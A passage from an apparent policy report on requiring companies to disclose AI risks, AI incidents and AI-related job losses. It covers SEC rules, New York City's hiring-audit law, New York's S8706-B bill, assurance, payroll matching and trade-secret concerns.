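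Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, examined 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK-listed companies. They used a language model to classify each passage about AI and grade how specific it was. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, close to the US figure. To earn the top grade, a passage had to describe a specific mechanism and give concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. One of their examples is a company that sets aside £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU's AI Act.

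Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports earned the top grade for AI risk. Pure boilerplate was also uncommon. Of the reports that mentioned AI risk, 78.5% got the middle grade, which means they named an area such as regulation but didn't explain what the company was doing about it. The method is a little harsh because each report received the grade most of its passages had, so a report with one detailed paragraph and three vague ones counted as vague.

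The AI risks that British companies named were mostly about competition, cyberattacks and technical failures. The share of reports that mentioned effects on the workforce rose from 0.3% to 8.5%. On AIM, London's market for smaller companies, only 6.4% of reports mentioned AI risk, compared with 57.8% on the main market. AIM's lighter rules or its companies' smaller size could explain the gap. The SEC's May 2026 proposal to excuse most US companies from reporting risk factors could produce a similar gap.

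### What went wrong and what companies had warned about

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared the warnings with records of real harm. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and identified the companies that had provided or used the AI in each. They used language models to sort the incidents and the companies' risk statements into the same 24 types of harm. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed with the SEC both before and after the incident.

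In half of these cases (950), no company involved mentioned that type of harm either before the incident or in its next report. In another 845, a company mentioned it both times. For example, in November 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned about that type of harm. The same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, a type of harm that Alphabet's filings didn't mention before or afterwards.

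The matching was generous, since almost half of the matches that the researchers confirmed rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. The true share of incidents that companies had usefully warned about is therefore lower than half. The databases also depend on news coverage, which favours large companies in English-speaking countries, and five companies accounted for 76% of the matched incidents.

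Materiality explains much of the pattern. Filings covered 67% of incidents in which a system failed or someone attacked it, but only 2% of those that damaged society more broadly, for example through disinformation. A car that crashes exposes its maker to lawsuits, while few people can sue over the decline of independent news. Companies had warned in advance of 58% of incidents involving AI they provided, but only 24% of those involving AI they merely used. This result matters most for ordinary employers, because most of those a deployment rule would cover only use other firms' AI.

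Coverage has improved quickly, with the share of incidents that companies missed falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But a company can improve its coverage by listing more types of harm, and research on cybersecurity suggests that this can make warnings less informative. Allmendinger and colleagues cite studies which found that companies that warned about cyberattacks were more likely to suffer them, so the warnings were useful to investors. The link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies then added warnings whether or not they were particularly exposed.

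Companies also rarely acknowledged that a risk had become real. After 378 of the 845 incidents whose type they had mentioned both times, they left the text unchanged, and after another 368 they made changes that added nothing about that type of harm. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents. Jaworski and Sutton found a similar pattern in Britain, where they could confirm descriptions of actual AI incidents in only four of the 9,821 reports.

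### The committee's recommendation and Atkins's answer

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which had asked for fixed workforce figures in 2023, took up AI on December 4, 2025. According to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025*, 14 members voted for its recommendation, two voted against and two abstained. The committee wanted the SEC to make companies:

- define what they mean by "artificial intelligence"
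- disclose how their board oversees the use of AI, if it does
- report how they use AI and, if material, its effects on internal operations and, separately, on consumers

Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that companies would report effects on operations, including layoffs and retraining. An airline might report, under consumer matters, how AI influences its prices. The committee thought existing disclosures were "uneven and inconsistent" and cited a finding that only 15% of S&P 500 companies disclosed anything about board oversight of AI. It suggested adding the guidance to existing items of Regulation S-K and giving companies up to a year to prepare.

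The recommendation doesn't include incident reporting and barely covers risk. *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025), a post on The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability, criticised this gap. It also argued that companies should report harm from AI that their suppliers and competitors use.

The dissenters' public objections were mostly about timing. *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (Ervine, 2025) reports that John Gulliver, a committee member, was concerned about adding requirements while the SEC was trying to cut them. The D&O Diary cites a member who voted no because the recommendations went in the "exact opposite direction" from the Commission. Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw called the recommendation very helpful, but the other commissioners who spoke about it had doubts. In *Remarks by Commissioner Uyeda for Investor Advisory Committee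 Meeting*, Uyeda (2025) said that companies might struggle to separate AI's effects from the rest of their business, the same difficulty the support centre had in counting lost jobs. Hester Peirce worried that companies would set up superfluous oversight bodies just to have something to disclose, which would be symbolic compliance. Her fear is reasonable, since few boards would want to write that they don't oversee AI at all.

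Atkins (2025) rejected AI-specific requirements in *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*. He said that investors can rely on the current principles-based rules, which let companies explain how AI affects their results, risks and business model, and that the SEC should resist writing prescriptive rules for every "new thing" that affects a business. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor who led the committee's discussion of the recommendation, notes that the SEC must respond to it in writing. The agency has not adopted any AI-specific disclosure rule.

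Atkins claims that companies will raise a subject once it is material, and that what they write will inform investors. Experience supports the first claim. Most companies added a workforce section under the human capital rule, and companies began writing about AI risk without any rule that mentions AI. Companies have a strong reason to mention a material risk because they can be sued for misleading investors about it.

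The second claim is much weaker. Many companies responded to the human capital rule with praise and left out unflattering figures. That rule is also stronger than Item 105, because it names its subject and calls for the measures that managers use. Item 105 does neither for AI. Atkins described the principles-based rules as designed "to allow companies to inform investors of material impacts", and companies have mostly used that freedom to name risks in general terms.

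### Possible harms, controls and events

A company can report three kinds of content about deployment risk. The table shows what the bank might write for each.

| Content | What the bank might write | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harms | Our AI may make inaccurate or biased decisions. | Almost nothing |
| Controls | We test every model for bias before we use it. | Whether the tests took place |
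| Events | Our AI wrongly refused 212 applicants last year. | The number, against complaints, payments and court records |

A list of possible harms is nearly impossible to prove false because it covers only what may happen. The bank could publish the same sentence whether it had no errors that year or thousands. A researcher can compare many companies' lists with later incidents, as Allmendinger and colleagues did, but a longer list will always do better on that test.

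Controls are easier to check, at least for an auditor or inspector who can ask for the test results. But a control may exist and still not work, as when a reviewer has 34 seconds per decision. For financial years starting in 2026 or later, the UK Corporate Governance Code asks boards to declare whether their material controls were effective. Jaworski and Sutton think this may make statements about AI more concrete, though the Code doesn't cover AI specifically or apply to AIM companies.

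Of the three, only a record of events can be checked against records that other people keep. Requiring one may also change what companies do. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study which found that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But regulators have to define what counts as an event, when companies must report it, and what amount of activity to compare the number of events with. They got one of these wrong in the rules for cyberattacks and in those for self-driving cars.

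### The cyber incident rule

In July 2023 the SEC adopted a rule that makes public companies report material cyber incidents on Form 8-K, the form for significant events that occur between periodic reports. Under Item 1.05, a company must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident, and its actual or likely material impact. It must file within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. A company that takes three weeks to decide can file almost a month after the attack, although the rule forbids unreasonable delay in deciding.

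Some of the first filings reported incidents that companies hadn't found to be material. In January 2024, Microsoft reported that hackers had read some of its senior leaders' email, and that the intrusion had not materially affected its operations. Hewlett Packard Enterprise filed a similar report days later. That May, the head of the SEC's corporation finance division asked companies to report such incidents under a different item of the form, so that investors would know an Item 1.05 filing meant a material incident.

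Early reports could also be badly wrong about the damage. In February 2024 the health insurer UnitedHealth reported an attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments. It said it suspected a foreign government and had not determined that the attack was likely to affect its finances materially. The attackers were in fact a ransomware gang, and the attack cost UnitedHealth about $3 billion that year and exposed the data of roughly 190 million people.

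Business groups cite cases like this to argue against the rule. They told the SEC in 2026 that it produces premature disclosure and exposes companies to lawsuits over incomplete early reports, according to freewritings.law, a legal blog. They want the agency to repeal Item 1.05 or define an incident more narrowly, and SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) asks for the same relief for foreign companies. They have a point about the four-day deadline, but a company can file an amendment when it learns more. UnitedHealth's first report was wrong about the cause and the cost, but investors still learned of the attack within days.

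A materiality trigger is a bigger problem for AI incidents. Velazquez mentions a rule of thumb that a matter is material if it could affect 0.5% of gross profit. If the bank has a gross profit of $2 billion, the threshold is $10 million. Suppose its AI wrongly refuses 3,000 applicants, and each loan would have earned the bank $400. The bank has lost $1.2 million, so by this test it doesn't have to report the mistake, even though it affected 3,000 people. The rule of thumb isn't the law, and a lawsuit or scandal could make the same mistake material, but the bank would then be reporting the lawsuit or scandal rather than the harm to applicants.

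### Self-driving cars

For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report the miles they drove and every "disengagement", meaning each time the technology failed or safety required the test driver to take over. In 2019 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reported 110 disengagements in 1.45 million miles, or 7.6 per 100,000 miles. The Chinese company Baidu reported six in about 108,000 miles, or 5.5 per 100,000, so it appeared to be ahead.

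The comparison was nearly worthless. With only six disengagements, Baidu's underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 12 per 100,000 miles. The two companies may have driven on very different roads, and each decided for itself which takeovers were necessary for safety. The measure also made cautious companies look worse, because a company that told its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble would report more disengagements than one that told them to wait.

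The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency, chose a more clearly defined event to trigger reports. Since 2021 it has required companies to report serious crashes if an automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Reportable crashes include those involving a death or an airbag deployment, criteria that leave little room for judgement. The 30-second window also stops a company from avoiding a report because its software switched off just before the crash.

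But the federal order doesn't require companies to report miles driven. The first figures, published in June 2022, covered 392 crashes of cars with driver-assistance systems, 273 of them involving Teslas. These figures couldn't show whether Tesla's system was more dangerous, because the reports didn't include how far each company's customers had driven with the system on. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company automatically, whereas many other carmakers learned of a crash only when a customer complained or a lawyer wrote to them. Some of Tesla's large share was therefore due to Tesla learning about more of its crashes.

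### Rates, and companies that look harder

An AI incident report would need a clear definition of an incident and a denominator, such as the number of claims an insurer's AI handles. Suppose one insurer's AI handles 400,000 claims a year and causes 12 incidents, while a smaller insurer's AI handles 20,000 and causes four. Ranking companies by total incidents would make the larger insurer look worse, but the smaller insurer's rate is nearly seven times as high, at 20 incidents per 100,000 claims compared with 3.

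Both rates depend on what a company counts as a task and as an incident. If the AI takes eight steps to handle each claim and the larger insurer counts every step as a task, it would report 12 incidents in 3.2 million tasks, or about 0.4 per 100,000. A loan model that refuses qualified applicants for eight months could count as one incident, or as 3,000 if each refusal is counted. A regulator would have to define both terms, probably separately for each industry. Claims handled and loans decided are reasonable units for tasks because companies already count them for other purposes.

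A fixed rate can still mislead, because a company has to find an incident before it can report it. Suppose the larger insurer's AI caused 40 incidents, but the insurer learned of only the 12 that customers complained about. A competitor with the same software and the same 400,000 claims also has 40 incidents and gets 12 complaints, but its staff investigate unusual payments and find another 24. The competitor would report 9 incidents per 100,000 claims, three times the first insurer's rate. If customers or regulators punished it for the higher rate, it would have a reason to investigate less the next year.

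Random checks wouldn't solve this on their own. With 40 incidents in 400,000 claims, an insurer that checked 4,000 claims at random would most likely find none. A better remedy is for companies to break down their incident counts by how they found the incidents. Both insurers would then report 12 incidents from complaints, which readers could compare, and the competitor would report another 24 from its own checks. The rule could rely most on events that leave a record outside the company, such as a complaint upheld by an ombudsman, a court judgment or a hospital visit. A company has little control over whether these come to light, as with a deployed airbag.

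## Checking the reports and punishing false ones

An insurer that knew of 12 harmful errors by its AI could report only five. An ombudsman might have complaints about the other seven, but someone would have to compare them with the insurer's report. How accurately companies report depends partly on who might catch a false figure and what the consequences would be. The table lists five ways to catch false figures and shows whether each covered the human capital text in 10-Ks.

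| Check | How it works | Human capital text in 10-Ks |
|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | Investors or the SEC act against a false statement | Covered |
| Regulator's questions | SEC staff review filings and write to companies | Covered, if the staff choose to ask |
| Assurance | An outside reviewer tests the figures | Not required |
| Matching | An agency compares the figures with other records | Not part of the rule |
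| Tips from staff | An employee reports a false figure | Covered |

SEC staff must review every listed company's filings at least once every three years, but they decide what to ask about. According to Commissioner Lee, they sent only one letter on climate disclosure in two and a half years, which suggests that loosely worded requirements get little attention. Financial auditors read the rest of the 10-K for conflicts with the financial statements, but they don't test figures such as the employee turnover rate.

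That leaves liability, but companies are rarely held liable for vague statements. To win a fraud case, investors must show that a statement was false, that it mattered, that the company knew it was false or was reckless, and that they lost money because of it. Suppose the garden retailer, whose turnover was 30% counting every exit, wrote that it "retains talented people". Nobody could prove this false, and courts usually dismiss such cases because they regard general praise as "puffery" that no reasonable investor relies on. If the retailer instead wrote that its turnover was 12% including seasonal staff, anyone with access to its personnel system could prove it wrong.

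A company takes even less legal risk by leaving a measure out. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main antifraud rule over an omission unless it makes another statement misleading. The SEC can still charge a company for leaving out something Item 101(c) requires. But it would have to show that managers focused on the missing measure and that the measure was material, and the company holds most of the evidence on both.

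### The SEC's cases over false claims about AI

The SEC has used its antifraud powers against "AI washing", the practice of exaggerating or inventing a company's use of AI. Its first two cases, in March 2024, were against investment advisers. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*, a law firm's review of the cases, reports that Delphia advertised that its AI could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", and that Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC found these claims false or misleading, and the two firms paid $400,000 in total. Delphia paid $225,000 of that for statements it made over four years, according to PLANADVISER's *2 Advisers Fined for ‘AI Washing’ Marketing Violations*.

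Later that year the SEC settled with another adviser, Rimar Capital USA, and with its parent company, its chief executive and a board member over claims that AI ran its automated trading, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2024). The two individuals paid $310,000 in penalties.

Two cases from 2025 are closer to AI reporting, because the false claims were about how much work people still did. Presto Automation, a listed company that sold voice-ordering software to drive-through restaurants, had said its product eliminated the need for staff to take orders. The SEC found in January that people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. It imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and poor finances. In April the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million by saying AI completed customers' purchases.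 Prosecutors alleged that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that contract workers in the Philippines made the purchases by hand.

The newest cases are cruder. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes an SEC suit against two shell entities that allegedly impersonated advisers at real firms, offered trading signals from a nonexistent AI, and took $12.5 million from more than 300 investors. The alleged scheme used the AI claim only to attract investors. More important for ordinary companies, *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the enforcement chief, David Woodcock, said in October 2026 that the agency was reviewing what AI companies tell investors. *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* (Law360) adds that SEC lawyers are looking for companies that fail to properly disclose their use of AI.

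That could eventually reach companies that leave things out, but in all these cases people were punished for claiming too much. The insurer that could count 60 or 340 jobs replaced by AI would take some risk by boasting of 340, and very little by reporting 60 or saying nothing. Delphia also got into trouble partly because its claim was definite. Companies that learn from these cases will disclose less, and more vaguely, unless a rule requires a number.

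The penalties in the settled cases were also too small for informants to be rewarded. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects, but only when the penalties exceed $1 million, so an employee who had exposed Delphia, Global Predictions, Rimar or Presto would have earned nothing from that programme.

### A duty that employers can decide not to have

Under New York City's Local Law 144, a company's duty to report depends on its own account of how it uses software. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores job applicants. Employers that use one must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell candidates about the tool.

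The auditor calculates an impact ratio. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7 (35 ÷ 50). US discrimination regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look more closely. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.3 and still comply. Illinois, by contrast, has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026), two lawyers at Nelson Mullins.

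New York City's AI hiring law covers software only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), software does this only when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

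If an employer gives 40% of the weight to the software's score, 35% to an interview and 25% to a work sample, the law applies because the score has the most weight. If the employer swaps the first two weights, it can conclude that it needs no audit, posting or notice, even though most candidates would rank nearly the same. Nobody outside the company sees the weights, and an employer that never wrote any down can describe them as it likes.

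In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked compliance with the law a few months after it took effect. They had 155 Cornell students search the websites of 391 employers for the audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found that 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Most of the employers were ones that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not apply to warehouses or shops.

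The researchers don't conclude that the 95% of employers with no audit on their sites broke the law. Such an employer may not use this kind of software, may not have heard of the law, may have decided that its software falls outside it, or may be hiding an audit. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether any of the others are breaking the law. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered.

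Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. People who work in the audit industry told the same research group that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit with two ratios under 0.8 before the study began. Employers have a reason to hide a bad ratio, because it is evidence for anyone suing over discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost more than the city's fines. Companies with high injury rates also stayed silent, but here the law was supposed to forbid it.

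The total grew slowly. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find only 44 audit reports up to November 2024, sixteen months after enforcement began.

### The audit of the enforcers, and what has changed since

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. In June 2025, then-commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the City Council that the agency had not received many complaints (Mayuga 2025, in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law when it passed.

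That December the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective". The auditors had phoned the city's 311 hotline with test questions about hiring tools, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. If real complaints were routed the same way, only about a quarter reached the agency. Few applicants could have known to complain in the first place, because most employers weren't posting the notices that would have told them software was scoring them.

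DCWP had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. DCWP hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help. So the agency did badly even at the easy part, reading public documents.

DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and seeing demonstrations of their tools. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, says that Levine has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among the agency's priorities. The city has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how these tools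 affect employees.

These changes should fix the lost phone calls. They may do little about null compliance, because a regulator can test an employer's claim to be exempt only by finding out how the employer weighs the software's score. Wright and colleagues wrote that Local Law 144 gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. But WilmerHale says the commissioner can issue subpoenas, so the agency may have more power to investigate than it has used.

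A better-drafted law would take the decision away from the employer. One way is to make employers that claim an exemption file a signed statement giving the reason. Filing nothing would then be a violation, and a false reason would be a false statement, which regulators know how to punish. Another way is to base the duty to report on something outsiders can see, such as company size.

### What New York State's bill would punish

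S8706-B, the bill awaiting Governor Hochul's decision, takes the second route. It covers businesses based on their size and stock listing, whether or not they think they use AI. A company with nothing to declare would file zeros, so the Department of Labor could see who hadn't filed. But a company could still avoid disclosure when filling in the form, by deciding that none of its job losses were "due in full or in part" to AI.

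The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) would impose a civil penalty of up to $500 a day on a business that "fails to report." That comes to at most $182,500 a year, a third of the $547,500 maximum for a single continuing violation of Local Law 144. The yearly maximum would be about $3,600 per employee for a company of 51 people and less than $2 per employee for a bank with 100,000.

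Few companies would pay even that. A company that receives a notice of violation has 90 days to correct the violation, and if it does, the labor commissioner "shall waive or reduce" the penalty. A company could therefore ignore the March 1 deadline, wait for a notice, file within 90 days and perhaps owe nothing. The department's report is due by June 29. If the department sends its notices after March 31, the 90 days end after the report is due, and late filers can miss the published totals without being fined.

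The bill doesn't specify whether an inaccurate report counts as a failure to report. The penalty applies to a business that fails to report "pursuant to the requirements of this section", so the department could argue that a form with blank lines isn't a report. That would be much harder to argue about a form that is complete but wrong. The bill requires estimates, so the support centre could report 0, 40, 50 or 80 lost jobs and defend any of those figures. New York separately makes it a crime to file a document with a public office knowing that it contains a false statement, but prosecutors would have to prove that the company didn't believe its own estimate.

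During the Senate debate, George Borrello, a Republican, called the bill "very onerous" because of the fine, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). He also asked whether using ChatGPT to make an advertisement, instead of hiring someone, would count. That question is a better objection than the fine, since a company that answers it wrongly in good faith has little to fear from this bill. Heavier fines would be unfair while companies have to guess at such answers, but reasonable for headcounts, hours and dates, which a company can get right if it tries.

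### What outside assurance can and can't catch

Companies that report under the EU's sustainability standards, including the workforce standard, must have an outside reviewer check the report. The reviewer is usually their financial auditor and gives "limited assurance", which means asking questions, looking for implausible numbers and stating that nothing suggests the report is materially wrong. "Reasonable assurance", the level of a financial audit, requires enough testing to state that the report is right. The EU had planned to require reasonable assurance eventually, but dropped that plan in the 2026 Omnibus I directive.

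The bank with 12 loan reviewers reports 84 hours of review a day. A limited check would probably pass this figure, because 12 people working 7 hours each makes 84. A proper test would compare it with the review software's logs for a sample of days. If the reviewers spend a quarter of their time in meetings and on customers' complaints, the logs would show 63 hours.

Even limited assurance helps with omissions, because the reviewer also looks at how the company decided what was material. A company that leaves out its turnover rate therefore has to show the reviewer its reasoning, which American companies don't have to show anyone unless the SEC asks.

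The reviewer can only check a figure against a definition, though. If the insurer states what it means by AI, any of its counts, from 60 jobs to 340, could receive a clean opinion. Local Law 144 had a milder form of this problem. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also let them exclude some periods from the data if they disclosed the exclusion.

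Under both laws, clients choose and pay their reviewers, which gives the reviewers some reason to be lenient. But an EU company has to publish the assurance opinion with its report, so it can't withhold a bad review, as some New York employers apparently did.

### Matching job figures to payroll records

Regulators can check anything that shows up in pay more cheaply. Nursing homes' reported staffing fell once the government took the figures from payroll records. Most US employers already report each employee's pay every quarter to a state unemployment insurance agency, and they file federal payroll tax returns that give their total wages and number of employees. New York's Department of Labor runs the state's unemployment insurance, so it could compare those quarterly pay records with the AI reports it would receive under S8706-B.

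Take the New York site that went from 500 employees to 405 after it introduced AI software for customer service and invoicing.

| Item | Company's figure | Record that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Employees at start and end | 500 and 405 | Quarterly wage reports |
| People who left and joined | 110 and 15 | Names that vanish from the wage reports, or first appear in them |
| Dismissals | 40 | Unemployment claims, but not everyone claims |
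| Employees with shorter hours | 50 | Lower pay, which can have other causes |
| Customer service staff | 200, then 125 | None in most states, whose wage reports don't give occupations |
| Contract workers no longer needed | 90 | The contractor's wage reports, which don't name its customers |
| Start of AI use | March | None |

The timing just about works. Someone who leaves in November still appears in the fourth-quarter wage report, so the department would have to wait for the first-quarter report, due on April 30. That is two months after companies file their AI reports and two months before the department has to publish.

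Matching can show the department where to ask questions, though it can't show that AI caused anything. Suppose the site reported that AI had displaced nobody and left no positions unfilled, but the wage records showed a net loss of 95 people, nearly a fifth of the staff. The department could ask what happened, and it would have more reason to ask if the company had told its shareholders about savings from AI. New York had no such comparison to back up its unused checkbox for automation on layoff notices.

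New York's records cover only jobs in New York, so they can't be used to check a bank's worldwide figure. They also track workers by legal employer, so if a hotel group moves 300 cleaners to a subsidiary with its own tax number, 300 people seem to leave although nobody's work has changed.

Several of the most important AI items leave no record with the government. A growing company that avoids hiring 50 people has no departures to match against government records. Only the company's own logs might show which tasks software took over, how long a reviewer looked at each case and which errors nobody noticed. New York City has the same difficulty with its own agencies. A state audit found that the city relies on them to report which AI tools they use (Route Fifty 2026, in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*). The city replied that its latest annual list had a record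 number of tools, which could mean that agencies are reporting better or just using more tools.

For these items, a rule could require companies to keep their logs for inspection, and it could rely more on their staff to catch false reports. Claims handlers know which calls the chatbot now answers, and loan reviewers know they get 34 seconds. But they can't object to a false report they never see, and S8706-B doesn't require anyone to publish individual employers' reports. If an employer had to show its staff the form it filed, several hundred people could spot a mistake.

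## Cost, trade secrets and legal limits

Employers have objections to AI reporting besides the difficulty of saying why a job disappeared. Reports take staff time, competitors may read them, and the US Constitution limits what a government can make a company say. Each objection is much stronger against some parts of a report than against others.

### What reports cost

Good figures on what companies spend to comply are scarce, because agencies usually estimate the cost of a rule before anyone has complied with it. The estimates can be badly wrong. In 2016 the EEOC decided that employers with at least 100 staff should add pay data to the report they already filed on race and gender. It expected this to cost about $54 million a year, or less than $900 per employer. In 2019, after a court ordered the agency to collect the data, it raised its estimate to more than $600 million a year, largely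 because many employers file a separate report for each site. It then dropped the requirement. Neither figure measures what employers spent.

The SEC expected disclosing the CEO pay ratio to cost about 3,600 companies $1.3 billion at first and $526 million a year after that, or roughly $360,000 and then $145,000 a year each. Much of the expected work was combining payroll records from different countries and systems, which companies also described to Bourveau and colleagues as a serious difficulty.

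An AI report that covered only jobs in one state would avoid most of that work. Headcounts, dismissals and hours come from the company's existing payroll. The annual report proposed in New York's S8706-B would probably cost more per figure, because someone would have to ask managers in every department why each position went unfilled. The Business Council of New York State also complains that the bill lets the Department of Labor add requirements at any time, so employers can't plan for a fixed form. The complaint is fair, but the department could address it by publishing each year's form before the year begins, which would also let employers keep the right records from the start.

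Small companies pay more per employee to report because much of the work is the same at any size. Suppose a report takes 100 hours plus an hour for every 20 employees, at $60 an hour. A company with 60 employees would spend $6,180, or $103 per employee. A company with 6,000 would spend $24,000, or $4 per employee.

### Where to set the threshold

New York's bill would reach much smaller companies than most reporting laws do.

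| Rule | Companies that must report |
|---|---|
| Danish pay statistics | More than 35 employees |
| New York's S8706-B | More than 50 employees, or any listed company |
| EEOC workforce report | At least 100 employees |
| British gender pay gap | At least 250 employees |
| EU workforce standard | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in revenue |
| California social media reports | At least $100 million in revenue |
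| California emissions reports | More than $1 billion in revenue |

The listed-company test is odd for a bill like S8706-B, which sends the reports to a labour department, because covering every listed company makes sense for a rule that serves investors. A listed biotechnology company with 12 employees would have to report, while a private company with 50 employees would not.

A threshold can also change how many people companies employ. French firms used to take on a long list of duties when they reached 50 employees, including a works council and a profit-sharing scheme, and more than twice as many firms had 49 employees as had 50. One annual form is a much lighter burden, so few New York companies would limit hiring to avoid it.

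The more serious problem is that replacing workers with AI can exempt a company from reporting. The bill covers only companies with more than 50 employees, and it doesn't specify when to count them. Suppose an accounting firm with 60 employees replaces ten of them with AI during 2026. If the department counted on December 31, the firm would not have to file a report, but a similar firm that replaced nobody would. The state's totals would then leave out some of the small companies that AI had changed most.

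The department could fix this by using each company's highest headcount during the year. Lawmakers could also use revenue, as California does, since replacing staff with software doesn't reduce revenue. But a revenue test alone would miss a call-centre operator with 1,500 employees and $60 million in sales, so a rule could cover any company that meets either threshold.

A higher employee threshold would lose less information than the number of exempt firms suggests. The British threshold of 250 employees exempts nearly all firms but still covers 40% of employment. A state could require the full report from companies of that size and survey a sample of smaller ones, which would spare most smaller companies the cost of $103 per employee.

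### What competitors could learn

The Business Council argues that S8706-B could expose trade secrets, because companies would have to describe their strategies, data protection and use of software. It thinks this risk remains even though the state would publish only totals. It also expects that companies would adopt AI more slowly if they had to document their plans for it.

Some of the figures would be useful to a competitor. At the New York site in the earlier example, customer service staff fell from 290 to 125 after the company introduced AI. If each employee cost $50,000 a year, a competitor could work out that the company was saving $8.25 million a year and that the software was worth buying. Interviews by Bourveau and colleagues showed that competitors read workforce reports.

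But competitors can already learn much of this. Dey and colleagues tracked departures from companies using millions of career histories, and a rival could buy similar data. Job advertisements show which roles a company has stopped filling, and some chief executives boast to shareholders about the staff they have replaced. A report published in March about the previous year would give rivals more precise information, but late. The Business Council's argument is strongest against requiring a company to list the software it uses, the purpose of each product and how it protects the data, because that would reveal more than a headcount.

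Totals can also expose a company if too few companies contribute to them. Suppose a county has two large hospitals, and the state reports that they left 180 positions unfilled because of AI. A hospital that left 60 unfilled would know that the other left 120. Statistical agencies therefore withhold any total that a few companies dominate. S8706-B calls for results by industry, location and business size but doesn't require this precaution, so the department would have to adopt it. It would then withhold some figures for smaller cities.

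### Who gets to see the figures

| How the state handles reports | Who sees one company's figures | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes them by name | Everyone | Companies with secrets or embarrassing figures |
| Publishes only totals | The agency | Workers, customers and investors |
| Keeps them confidential but admits researchers | The agency and approved researchers | The same groups, and legislators who need quick answers |

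Naming companies, as the British pay gap rules do, gives outsiders the most power. But it also makes companies less candid, because a company that expects a headline will report the lowest estimate it can defend. This is less of a problem for headcounts, because companies have little room to choose the number.

Publishing only totals protects companies, but it prevents anyone outside the agency from holding a particular company to account. If New York reported that insurers had displaced 6,000 people, a claims handler couldn't tell whether her employer had displaced 600 of them or none. The bank's customers couldn't learn that its reviewers had 34 seconds per decision.

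If firms filed their reports confidentially, researchers with access to them could at least answer general questions well. The Census Bureau already lets approved researchers analyse businesses' records in secure facilities, and its staff check the results before release. The British and Danish pay studies also relied on confidential records about individual workers. But research is slow. The study by Blundell and colleagues came out in 2024, six years after British firms published their first pay gaps.

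New York State Senate bill S8706-B requires the department to publish totals but has no clause that keeps individual reports confidential or opens them to researchers. A reporter could therefore request a company's form under the state's freedom of information law. That law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and records whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position, so disputes over individual forms might decide which ones are released.

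A state could publish the form's headcounts, contract worker numbers and review times by company name, and share the descriptions of software and strategy only with the agency and researchers. This would protect most of what a competitor could use.

### When a government can make companies speak

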